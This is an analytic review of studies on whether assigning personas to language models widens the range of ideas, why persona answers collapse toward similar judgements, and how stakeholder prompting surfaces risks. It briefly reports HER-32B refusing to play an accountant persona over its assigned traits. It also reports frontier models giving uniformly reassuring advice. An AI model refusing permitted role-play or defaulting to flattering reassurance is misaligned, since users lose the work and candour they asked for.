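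Without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas varied very little. The first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.22 categories between them, not far above the three that ten identical ideas would cover. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the lack of variety is getting worse as models advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, since its first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. Over full sessions without a persona, however, both newer models covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o.

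### Adding a draft-then-revise prompt

If a persona narrows the range of ideas in each session, a second instruction might widen it again. Deng and colleagues tried a draft-then-revise prompt, which they call chain-of-thought. The model writes ten short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then writes out the ideas.

People were given the same drafting and revising procedure, but only 83 of them passed the quality checks, so the comparison uses 83 sessions per condition. Drafting and revising raised the number of combinations the model covered from 85 to 152 with the plain prompt and from 190 to 240 with random personas. The procedure did not help people: those who used it covered 184 combinations, while those who worked in the usual way covered 196. The model with both random personas and the procedure covered 22 percent more combinations than the people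 who worked in the usual way.

But the prompt did more than add a revision step. It had the model draft all ten titles at once, whereas in the earlier conditions the model wrote its ideas one at a time and in full. The version with personas also told the model to think first about what the persona would value. In a check in the appendix, the researchers took the ideas the model had already written one at a time and asked it only to revise them. The number of combinations then rose from 85 to 103 with the plain prompt and from 190 to 203 with personas. The average for groups of ten persona sessions barely changed, from 57.4 to 57.6.

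Deng and colleagues gave two reasons why the procedure should work: short titles give the model less text to copy in later ideas, and the instruction to differ pushes it away from its usual answers. When the appendix check kept the instruction but dropped the short titles, most of the benefit disappeared. People using personas would therefore do better to ask for a list of brief points first and the detail afterwards.

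### Choosing a set of personas

A random draw of personas can easily contain several similar people, so Moon and colleagues design the set as a whole. Because they use only embeddings of the persona descriptions and never the answers, the same set can serve any task. They compare selecting personas from an existing pool with generating new ones, in each case aiming for either even coverage or maximum separation. Each of the four resulting methods produces a small set of personas.

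Selecting personas for even coverage is like placing five fire stations so that 90 percent of a town's houses are within the shortest possible drive. The algorithm lists the distance between every pair of personas in the pool, then searches the list for the smallest radius at which a set of five personas can cover 90 percent of the pool.

Selecting for maximum separation picks personas that are as far apart as possible, regardless of how well they cover the rest of the pool. The algorithm links the two most distant personas in the pool, then the next most distant pair, and so on, until five personas are all linked to each other. Because it adds links in order of distance, the closest two of these five are at least as far apart as the closest two in any other set of five.

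To generate personas that cover the embedding space evenly, the algorithm first divides the space into cells. At each step, it picks an occupied cell at random and has a language model write a new persona. If the new persona falls in the same cell, it may replace the one already there, and if it falls in an empty cell, that cell can be picked in later steps. This raised the share of occupied cells from 62.3 to 96.5 percent, and the coverage method then chose the final set from the larger pool.

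An evolutionary search aims to generate personas that are as far apart as possible. It picks parent personas that are far from their nearest neighbour or in a thinly populated region, and a language model rewrites them using written feedback on how isolated they are. The search admits offspring that are valid and isolated enough, removes near-duplicates among siblings, and repeats. The separation method then picks the final set. The closest two personas were 13.7 apart in a random set, 21.0 apart in a set selected for separation, and 24.4 apart in the evolved set.

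Moon and colleagues then had Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answer with and without these personas. On the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can, random personas raised the diversity of the answers by 8.7 percent. Evolved personas raised it by 78.8 percent but made the answers 5.1 percent less useful.

That diversity score measures how far the answers spread out in embedding space. The researchers also counted distinct kinds of use per valid answer, which is closer to what a person looking for ideas wants. This figure rose from 0.288 with no persona to 0.331 with random personas and 0.431 with evolved ones, or about 7, 8 and 11 kinds of use in a batch of 25. Evolved personas therefore produced about 50 percent more kinds of use than no persona, a smaller gain than the 79 percent rise in the diversity score.

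Random personas did much better on Infinity-Chat's open-ended questions, raising the Vendi diversity score for 50 answers from 1.39 with no persona to 2.17. Evolved personas reached 2.81, which is still low for that many answers.

Moon and colleagues also ran the Alternative Uses Task with a prompt that other researchers had tuned for creativity. Adding evolved personas to that prompt raised its diversity score by 18.6 percent, to 6.11, so the prompt alone scored about 5.2. Evolved personas with the ordinary prompt scored 2.53. Answers to the creativity prompt were rated less useful, at about 3.4 compared with 4.08 for the evolved personas. Still, someone who only wants unusual uses for a tin can would get more from asking for them directly than from any of these persona sets, and the most from doing both.

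### Do distant personas give distant answers?

Choosing personas by the distance between their descriptions only makes sense if personas with more distant descriptions also give more distant answers. Moon and colleagues tested this across 14 configurations on each of two tasks. The correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task (90 percent interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on Infinity-Chat (0.12 to 0.81).

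These results are weak. The first interval includes zero, so the Alternative Uses data are compatible with no relation. Taken at face value, the correlations mean that the distance between personas accounts for 16 percent of the variation in answer spread on one task and 30 percent on the other.

A more controlled comparison is more favorable to the method. Moon and colleagues compared six pairs of persona sets that differed only in whether the set was chosen for coverage or for separation. In all six pairs, and on both tasks, the set chosen for separation produced more spread-out answers. These twelve results are consistent but not independent, because the same pools and persona sets recur.

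Testing the personas on the actual question would be safer. Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by the spread of the first ideas it produces, not by how elaborate or realistic the personas are. For the triage software, that means running each persona once and dropping any whose first risk is already on the list. A retired nurse and a retired paramedic may have quite different descriptions but both give missed chest pain as their first risk.

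### How much detail does a persona need?

Kambhatla and colleagues tested this by cutting PersonaHub descriptions down to their first clause. For example, a public-relations manager with expertise in press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". They then put the short personas through the same creative-writing test as the full ones.

The detail in the persona descriptions made almost no difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.26 on n-gram diversity with the full descriptions and 3.23 with the short ones. With a length limit, the scores were 3.38 and 3.37, only slightly above the 3.32 for the limit alone. In Llama-3.3-70B, the gain over the limit alone almost disappeared.

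Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity mainly in larger models, but their n-gram scores give little support for that. Without a length limit, full personas raised the score by 0.04 in two small Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters), lowered it by 0.03 in the 70-billion one and raised it by 0.11 in DeepSeek-V3. The large increase in DeepSeek-V3 could just as well come from something specific to that model as from its size.

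Sample answers in the paper's appendix show that a score for wording can detect a change in phrasing but miss a repeated mistake. Asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama-3.3-70B recommended Palm Springs, which is on the far side of Los Angeles. It recommended Palm Springs again when given the persona of a PR manager, and again as a PR manager who works with influencers, this time praising the architecture as a backdrop for photos.

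In another prompt, aliens have given someone the power to solve any problem on earth, and the model has to say what that person would do. With no persona, DeepSeek-V3 chose disease, hunger and the climate. As "an academic", it chose climate change, poverty and disease, and included peer review. As an academic who specializes in historical clothing, it chose the waste and exploitation of fast fashion, and proposed reviving old dyeing techniques. In this case the more detailed persona produced a new idea, but the difference would barely show up in a count of repeated word sequences.

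These are single examples, but they suggest that detail helps when it introduces a subject that the question and the bare role leave out. For the triage software, "a patient" leaves the model to imagine a typical patient, while the man who calls his chest pain indigestion introduces the risk that someone will mistake a serious symptom for a minor one. Another two sentences about his hobbies would probably make him more vivid without introducing a new subject.

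Kambhatla and colleagues also compared the content of DeepSeek-V3's answers under full and short personas, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.79. They read this as high overlap, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers from the same persona would be. The overlap was greater for longer prompts, and the researchers suggest that detailed instructions override the persona. If so, a persona would affect the answer to a long brief about the triage system less than the answer to a one-line question.

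### When people write with the ideas

People often use a model's ideas as raw material, and the variety might get lost at that stage. A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser raised this worry. People who could see plot ideas from GPT-4, all generated from the same prompt, wrote stories that raters found more creative but that were also more alike.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, replaced that prompt with ten personas. They had a language model propose 14 kinds of trait, such as cultural background and thinking style, and then write each persona as a profile of at least 100 words based on a random mix of traits. For each persona, GPT-4o wrote 30 three-sentence plots about adventures on other planets.

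Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings. Plots from the same persona averaged 87.4, and thirty plots from the plain prompt scored 91.0. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy. His plots had characters learning to talk to aliens through inflatable balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena from North America, an entrepreneur who reads graphic novels.

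The gap of about 4.5 points between the same persona and different personas is good evidence that switching persona changed the plots, though some of it may come from Carlos's jokes rather than his storylines. The gap of 3.6 points between the plain prompt and a single persona is harder to attribute to personas, because the plots were generated differently. The plain plots came from a different model, GPT-4, in 30 separate runs. Each persona's plots came from one request for a list of 31, and a model writing a list can avoid repeating itself.

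In the second part, people wrote 97 eight-sentence stories. One group had no help, another could ask for one plot from the pool of 300, and a third could ask for up to five. Doshi and Hauser had found that access to one plot made stories 0.87 points more similar to their group's average, and access to five plots made them 0.72 points more similar. Wan and Kalman found the stories 0.49 and 0.36 points *less* similar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

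With 97 stories, the 95 percent interval for the effect of one plot runs from about −1.4 to 0.5, which excludes the 0.87 rise in similarity that Doshi and Hauser measured. It's therefore reasonable to conclude that the plots from personas made the stories converge less than the earlier plots had. The evidence that they made the stories more diverse than unaided ones is much weaker. A statistical model of all the pairs of stories supports that claim for the one-plot group (p = 0.019), but a simpler test with one average per story gives p = 0.103 across the three groups. Wan and Kalman estimate that they had a 55 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and they call the result a proof of concept.

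The experiment also lacks a comparison group that received plots from the plain prompt, so the newer model, the higher-variety lists or the different participants could explain part of the improvement over Doshi and Hauser's results.

### Why the results differ

Deng and colleagues, Moon and colleagues, and Kambhatla and colleagues all drew on PersonaHub for random personas, but their results ranged from more than twice as many combinations to almost no change, so the source of the personas doesn't explain the difference.

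A large gain from personas can partly reflect how repetitive a model was without them. In the fitness experiment, random personas brought all three models to a similar level, between 198 and 215 combinations. With the plain prompt, the models differed more in proportion, ranging from 63 to 89. The same personas therefore multiplied GPT-4o's range by 2.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 3.4.

The task matters at least as much. Moon and colleagues used the same model and persona sets across tasks. Their random personas raised the Vendi score by 56 percent on Infinity-Chat, but only from 1.79 to 1.83 on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The difference makes sense because a dairy farmer has her own view of what makes a good weekend, but not of which nouns are unrelated. However, Infinity-Chat answers are also free text, so a persona's tone could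 account for some of the 56 percent.

Deng and colleagues compared many answers to one question, while Kambhatla and colleagues compared 100 answers to 100 different prompts and changed which persona answered which prompt. The scores from Kambhatla and colleagues show whether a collection of texts on many subjects keeps reusing phrases. That matters to people who build training data, but it can't show whether ten personas would give ten different answers to the same question.

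Changing the measure can also reverse a result. When diversity was measured by combinations of categories, GPT-4o scored much higher with random personas (208) than with the draft-then-revise prompt and no persona (162). When it was measured by similarity to the average embedding, the draft-then-revise prompt scored higher, at 9.3 compared with 8.5.

A small study from Meta shows the same problem in an extreme form. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of GPT-4.1 agents how new technology could improve the training of medical staff. When a doctor persona and a virtual-reality engineer persona worked separately, their ideas formed fairly distinct clusters, with a purity of 0.74, where 1 is complete separation and about 0.5 is none. Two agents without personas scored 0.53. But the pair without personas covered more themes,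 ten compared with eight. Pooling each pair's theme counts gives an entropy of 3.15 bits without personas and 2.75 with them.

The study used a single question and separate theme lists for the two pairs, so the difference in themes is only a hint. It does fit Deng and colleagues' finding that sessions narrow. The engineer kept returning to simulators, and the doctor had fewer themes than either plain agent. With only two personas, compared with Deng and colleagues' 99, there weren't enough different starting points to make up for the narrowing.

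## Do models given different personas still answer alike?

Models given different personas often still answer alike, especially when the question asks for a judgement instead of an idea. Persona collapse occurs when a user gives a model many different personas but the answers fall into a few similar groups. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for it by giving the same 1,144 personas to eight language models. Each persona answered alone, so discussion between personas can't explain any convergence.

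### How the test worked

Each persona combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, religion, occupation, income, medical history, hobbies and political leaning. The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations and dropped 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible combinations, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

Each persona took the BFI-44, a standard personality test that uses 44 statements, rated from 1 to 5, to measure five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Each also judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers had human answers only for the personality test, from 2,058 people in the United States.

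Xiao and colleagues treat each set of 44 ratings as a point in 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. They compare the personas' cloud with the human one on coverage, clustering and local dimension.

For coverage, the human answers serve as the reference. Each person x gets a neighbourhood that extends to the k-th nearest other person, at a distance rₖ(x). Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona:

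coverage = (number of people x whose nearest persona is within rₖ(x)) / (number of people)

Clustering is measured by the Hopkins statistic, which compares two kinds of distance. One, u, runs from a randomly placed point to the nearest persona, and the other, w, runs from a persona to its nearest neighbour:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the personas are scattered at random, u and w are about equal and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, most random points land in the gaps, u is much larger than w, and H approaches 1.

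Local dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring answers differ. In a space of dimension m, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^m, so the dimension can be estimated from the distances r₁, r₂ … rₖ to a point's nearest neighbours:

local dimension = −1 / [(1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(rₗ / rₖ)], summed over l = 1 to k − 1

Points along a line have a local dimension of about 1, even if the line winds past most of the human neighbourhoods and so gets high coverage.

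### What the eight models did

The table gives the personality results. "Options used" is the effective number of the five answer options that a population uses per statement. "Trait gap", explained below, is the difference between personas described as high and low on a trait.

| | Coverage | Local dimension | Hopkins | Trait gap | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | – | 3.69 |
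| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 13.7 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 9.6 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 7.8 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 7.7 | 3.02 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 11.0 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 4.49 |

The two CoSER models, HER-32B and MiniMax-M2-Her are role-play models, which developers have trained specifically to stay in character.

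The human coverage of 1.00 is too strict a yardstick, because it compares the sample with itself. If each neighbourhood extended to the fifth-nearest person, a fresh group of 1,144 people from the same population would miss about 11 percent of the neighbourhoods by chance, since (2,058/3,202)⁵ ≈ 0.11. Their coverage would be about 0.89. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 isn't far below that, but most of the other scores are. The personas also come from several countries, including India and Nigeria, so even a faithful set of personas might leave some American neighbourhoods empty.

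The gap in local dimension is harder to dismiss. Extending the radius around a person by 10 percent multiplies the number of neighbours by about 3.9 at the human dimension of 14.4, but by only about 1.6 at Qwen3-32B's 5.1. Some of the gap may come from the descriptions, because five of the 26 attributes are the traits that the test measures, each set to low, neutral or high. A model that used only those five levels could give at most 243 different sets of answers, varying in about five directions. That would match the results for most of the models quite well, and it would mean that the other 21 attributes added very little.

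Adding more personas didn't help much. Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas and found that coverage and local dimension rose only slowly as the subsets grew, while the clustering score moved further from 0.5.

MiniMax-M2-Her's personas reach only 6 percent of the human neighbourhoods, even though the model looks best on two other measures, with the highest local dimension and no clustering. Someone who filled in the test by rolling a five-sided die would get a similar profile, with every option in use and all 44 answers independent of each other. Real people's answers are related, so someone who agrees that she is talkative will rarely also agree that she is quiet. The self-introductions also suggest that much of this model's variety is noise. Only 17 percent of the variation in features such as word variety and hedging came from differences between personas, and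 the rest came from differences between repeated introductions by the same persona.

### Following a persona too closely

A natural remedy is to use models that follow their personas more faithfully. Xiao and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the trait level in the persona description and the test score. They measured the trait gap with Cohen's d, the difference between the high and low groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

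All five models with a correlation above 0.9 had a trait gap (d) of more than 7, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Xiao and colleagues note that personality differences between human groups are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and that psychologists call a d of 2 "huge".

That comparison is a bit unfair, because the personas were specified as high or low on the trait. If a trait follows a bell curve, comparing the top and bottom thirds of real people gives a d of about 4.1. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are unremarkable, but a gap of 13.7 is still greatly exaggerated. The high personas cluster at one end of the scale and the low ones at the other, with almost none in between.

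Less faithful models didn't produce better populations either. MiniMax-M2-Her had a correlation of only 0.41 and the lowest coverage of all.

Persona-specific training reduced coverage in the two model families the researchers could compare. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B after further training on characters from literature. Its coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and 83.7 percent of its personality answers were the neutral 3. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar training, and its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which went through persona training followed by reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers), had a higher local dimension, but its coverage was only 0.38. It isn't a direct continuation of the researchers' own model, so comparing the two gives only an approximate estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning.

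These findings come mostly from small open models, and none of the models tested were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had wider trait gaps and lower coverage than the smallest, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

### Moral judgements and self-introductions

A model whose personas answer alike on one task may give varied answers on another. CoSER-Llama-8B gave almost nothing but 3s on personality, but it used an effective 4.27 of the five options on the moral dilemmas, more than any other model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but used an effective 1.20 options on the dilemmas, and all its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

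However, it's unclear whether 4.27 options is a good result, because there are no human answers to the dilemmas to compare it with. MiniMax-M2-Her's personality scores show that wide variation can be mostly noise. A persona's political leaning explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in moral ratings in any model, so the personas' politics can hardly have caused CoSER-Llama-8B's variety.

The prompt may have contributed to this by telling the model to answer as an "impartial, third-person observer", which could lead it to set the persona's values aside. In each dilemma, the model judged whether the person telling the story or the others in it were in the wrong, and people may not split along political lines over such quarrels.

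Averaged over the models, 89 percent of self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86 percent the country, but only 57 percent mentioned politics, 30 percent age and 23 percent social class. The researchers counted mentions by matching keywords, so they would have missed a persona who hinted at being poor by describing her neighbourhood. Still, these gaps could matter in the triage example, where a patient persona may sound convincingly Brazilian but not mention that she can't afford to miss a shift, even though that might be why she leaves before anyone sees her.

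HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected an accountant persona partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness "might not align with a stable accounting career".

### Do richer descriptions help?

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to personas made them less distinct. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions about tastes and attitudes. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, and used the averages to measure how far apart the personas were.

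| Attributes in the persona | Qwen-72B, base | Qwen-72B, tuned | Llama-90B, base | Llama-90B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.13 | 14.38 | 8.23 | 14.19 |
| + education | 7.13 | 7.55 | 7.11 | 7.89 |
| + decision style | 6.89 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 7.17 |
| + background | 5.97 | 5.90 | 5.82 | 6.43 |

In the tuned Qwen model, the mean distance fell by 59 percent. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the descriptions from 12 tokens to 2,050, the distance ranged from 9.9 to 15.4 with no downward trend. Wording doesn't seem to matter much either, since three paraphrases of the same personas gave distances of 16.3, 16.3 and 16.8.

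One possible explanation is that a model given only age and gender relies heavily on both, whereas each attribute has less influence when there are five. The experiment doesn't test this, and distance between hidden states isn't the same as difference between answers.

To test the answers themselves, Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose pairs of social groups that disagree strongly in human data. They then checked whether personas from groups that disagreed more also gave answers that were further apart. If the personas preserved human disagreement, the correlation would be strongly positive. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of website design. But using only pairs with large disagreements narrows the range, which tends to weaken any correlation. The test also didn't compare detailed personas with simple ones, so it supports the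 general claim of collapse more than the claim that detail causes it.

In a separate test, simple personas also gave better predictions. The averaged guesses of personas defined by age and gender predicted whether a marketing email would get many clicks with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for detailed customer profiles. However, the test measured accuracy rather than how varied the answers were, and the detailed profiles may have had more in common because they all described likely customers.

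Some attributes were more stable than others when combined. In one Qwen model, ten personas built from stable combinations were 15.8 apart on average, compared with 5.9 for ten built from unstable combinations. The researchers found these combinations by trial, and which ones were stable depended on the model and the task.

### When readers prefer the uniform answer

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona collapse" in a different sense. A "persona" here is the approach a single reply takes, such as comforting, challenging or giving practical steps, and "collapse" means that a model takes the same approach to every situation. The researchers did not assign the models personas in their main comparison.

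Researchers compared highly rated human replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language-model judge sorted the replies into five approaches. Between 91.3 and 99.8 percent of the models' replies were supportive and reassuring, compared with 46.2 percent of the human ones. The effective number of approaches, calculated from entropy, was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for the models.

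Kumar and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, to imitate the human replies. Its replies became as varied as the human ones, but 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time, whether they were judging what the advice seeker would want now or what would help in the longer term. Much of the new variety was bad advice. Where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57 to 68 percent of the imitations were harsh and offered no way forward.

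So readers preferred the uniform default to that kind of variety, but they may not prefer uniformity in general. A later version learned from replies the model had written itself, guided by human replies, and was then trained for quality. In a second study, 159 raters ranked it above the default 56.3 percent of the time for longer-term help and 49.5 percent of the time for immediate preference. They also thought it somewhat more likely to do harm. In both studies, the raters judged advice given to other people, and nobody checked whether the advice worked.

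The advice study also suggests that the model can do more than its default answers show. When asked six times without guidance, the original model produced a constructive challenge at least once in only 7.9 percent of the cases that called for one. This rose to about 22 percent when the prompt described the approach of the human reply. Describing the approach resembles assigning a role, although here someone had already worked out which approach the situation needed.

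### Why do personas converge?

One possible cause is that models don't use most of the persona description. The self-introductions and the near-absence of politics from the moral ratings both suggest this, but only indirectly. To test it directly, researchers would have to change one attribute at a time and see whether the answers to each task change.

Another is that the model replaces the individual with a stereotype of the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of four models from 2023 with those of 3,200 people, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants spoke for their own group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

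When the models were asked what life is like for a member of the group, their answers as non-binary people were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons, and their answers as people with impaired vision were in 18 of 24. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase like "a blind person" mostly appears in writing about blind people, often by others. When they gave some personas a distinctive name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label, such as "a Black man", the answers often moved closer to what members of the group had written.

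The models also gave less varied answers than people from the same group on nearly every measure. When describing being non-binary, models tended to focus on others ignoring one's pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both he/him and they/them. Raising the temperature made the text incoherent before the answers became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the flattening, that training rewards the most likely text, is weak as it stands. Training on likelihood alone should keep minority answers, unless the model fails to learn them or later training removes them. The usual training loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), where p is the share of each answer in the training text and q is the model's probability for it. This loss is lowest when q equals p. If 30 percent of non-binary authors wrote about using he/him, a model that gave that answer 30 percent of the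 time would score better than one that never gave it.

Stereotypes can also enter through the personas themselves, because people often have a language model write them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest contained only census data on age, sex, race and state. In the others, a model added progressively more detail, from income and occupation to political views and finally a free-form life story. The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated election results were of the real ones. With life stories written by Llama 3.1 70B, every US state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. Personas with more model-written detail also tended to prefer expensive eco-friendly cars, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

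GPT-4.1 also leaned left in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), where 98.2 percent of the California personas voted Democratic, compared with 58.7 percent of actual voters. But Li and colleagues found one model, Yi-34B, that leaned strongly to the right.

The life stories were also unusually cheerful. Words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. This may matter more for the triage system than the politics. A model asked to invent twenty patients could well make them all resilient, with supportive families, and leave out anyone who is drunk, frightened of hospitals or on their fourth visit that month.

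The remaining possible explanation is that models are trained towards a single helpful voice. Xiao and colleagues call this plausible but unproven, because they tested no base models. Switching off step-by-step reasoning left Qwen3-32B's coverage at 0.64, which rules out only the written reasoning as the main cause.

Kumar and colleagues compared Olmo 3's training stages and found that the share of reassuring advice rose from 26.9 percent in the base model to 70.2 percent after the model learned to imitate example answers, then changed only slightly. This resembles the earlier finding that Olmo 3 lost much of its diversity at the imitation stage. However, Kumar and colleagues' result concerns the model's default voice, without a persona assigned by the user.

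Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results for assigned personas don't show that tuning made detailed personas more alike. The richest personas ended up about equally far apart in the tuned Qwen-72B and its base version, at 5.90 and 5.97, though raw distances in two models aren't strictly comparable. The researchers conclude that tuning amplifies the collapse, since distances shrank by 59 percent in the tuned model and by 35 percent in the base version. But the tuned model had the larger drop because its age-and-gender personas started much further apart.

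Wang and colleagues also found flattening in a model whose developers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. It had still learned from model-written answers, so it wasn't an untouched base model. The clearest evidence that training can narrow personas comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), in which training a model on harmful data left its internal differences between personas concentrated in fewer dimensions than harmless training did. Because this is an unusual case, it is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

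### Why the same kind of persona still widens a list of ideas

These results seem to contradict the fitness-product experiment, where random personas more than doubled the range of ideas, partly because the comparisons differ. Persona answers can be much less varied than people's and still more varied than those from a plain prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the models' personas were less varied than real people, but random personas gave the widest coverage of any prompt in three of the four models, and the plain prompt tended to give the narrowest. One of their questions was about the potential harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, which is close to asking what could go wrong with triage software.

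That can't be the whole explanation, because random personas matched people outright in the fitness experiment, so the task must matter too. A product idea needs a subject, and a persona supplies one. The dairy farmer can lead the model to farm work and the student to Zumba without either persona holding different values. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't require choosing a subject, so a persona can change it only by changing the judgement, and when making judgements the model seems to return to its usual answer.

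Results from the 1,144 personas offer some support for this, since the same personas did both kinds of task. More than half of the introductions stated the persona's politics, yet politics explained almost none of the variation in the moral ratings. The personality test fits less well because the personas' answers varied too much, but their descriptions practically contained the answers to that test, such as "extraversion: high". It may be more accurate to say that a persona changes what its description mentions and has much less effect on what the model would have to infer.

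Work on digital twins, which are personas built from detailed data about real individuals, fits this rule. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers correlated weakly with those of the people they represented (0.20 on average) and were only modestly more accurate than the model's answers without the personal data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports better results when the description includes a lot of information about the trait being studied.

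Distances between hidden states don't predict the range of ideas well either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured these distances for personas from PersonaHub, which supplied the random personas for the fitness experiment. In the tuned Qwen-72B, the personas' hidden states were only 6.8 apart, less than half the distance for the age-and-gender personas. By that measure PersonaHub would look like a poor choice for brainstorming, though the fitness experiment used other models.

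For the triage software, it therefore makes sense to ask personas which risks they see, but not to treat their ratings as independent opinions. If sixty patient personas all rate a missed heart attack as more serious than a leaked record, those ratings may all reflect the model's own ranking. Adding "cares more about privacy than about speed" to a persona's description would probably change its rating, but the user would then have supplied the disagreement. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which each persona and real patients would both list risks and rate a fixed list of them.

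## Do stakeholder, expert and adversary roles raise points a plain prompt misses?

Stakeholder roles seem to lead a model to raise more unusual risks than a plain prompt does. Expert roles don't reliably make its answers more accurate, and there is even less evidence on adversary roles. A direct test would count the distinct, valid points that a role adds beyond those from a plain prompt run on the same budget. Most studies have instead measured things like how novel the risks were, whether a group liked the tool, or how many verdicts matched an answer key.

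### How stakeholder prompting works

The usual procedure is to name the people a system affects, have the model answer as each of them, merge the answers, and look for conflicts between them.

*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the stakeholder approach. Before judging whether a character in a short scenario had done wrong, the model identified the stakeholders, examined the main character's motives, imagined the consequences for each stakeholder, put itself in each one's place, weighed the best and worst outcomes, and summarized. On 400 questions about everyday morality, GPT-4 chose the expected answer 86 percent of the time with this method and 78 percent with a plain prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 42 to 71 percent.

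Six steps produce far more text than a direct answer, but the extra length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since another multi-step prompt, which used a single perspective, lowered GPT-4's score to 60 percent. When Sel and colleagues added their steps one at a time, taking each stakeholder's place and weighing the outcomes helped most. The score doesn't count the consequences the model listed on the way to its answer, though these would matter more to someone reviewing triage software.

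In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), a study from IBM Research and the University of Copenhagen, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues turned the procedure into a pipeline for assessing AI risks. They applied it to fraud detection, self-driving vehicles and a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, a task fairly close to triage.

For each system, GPT-4o named three important types of user, three groups directly affected and three indirectly affected. The researchers inserted each stakeholder into the system's description, as in "surgeons using" the medical assistant, and paraphrased the result in six ways. They then ran every paraphrase through Risk Atlas Nexus, an IBM tool in which a language model selects risks from a fixed catalogue.

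The researchers combined every risk the tool had selected for any stakeholder into one list. They counted a risk as a stakeholder's concern only if the tool had selected it for all of that stakeholder's paraphrases, ignoring paraphrases for which it had selected nothing. If a risk counted for one stakeholder but not for another, they recorded a conflict. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for self-driving vehicles and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

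The pipeline also tries to explain the conflicts. For each stakeholder and risk, another tool writes a rule that gives reasons for the label (IF) and considerations against it (DESPITE). The researchers then look for cases where one stakeholder's IF resembles another's DESPITE. For example, one stakeholder may see no risk as long as a person reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite that review. If the disagreement is real, this could help a hospital find out what it is about.

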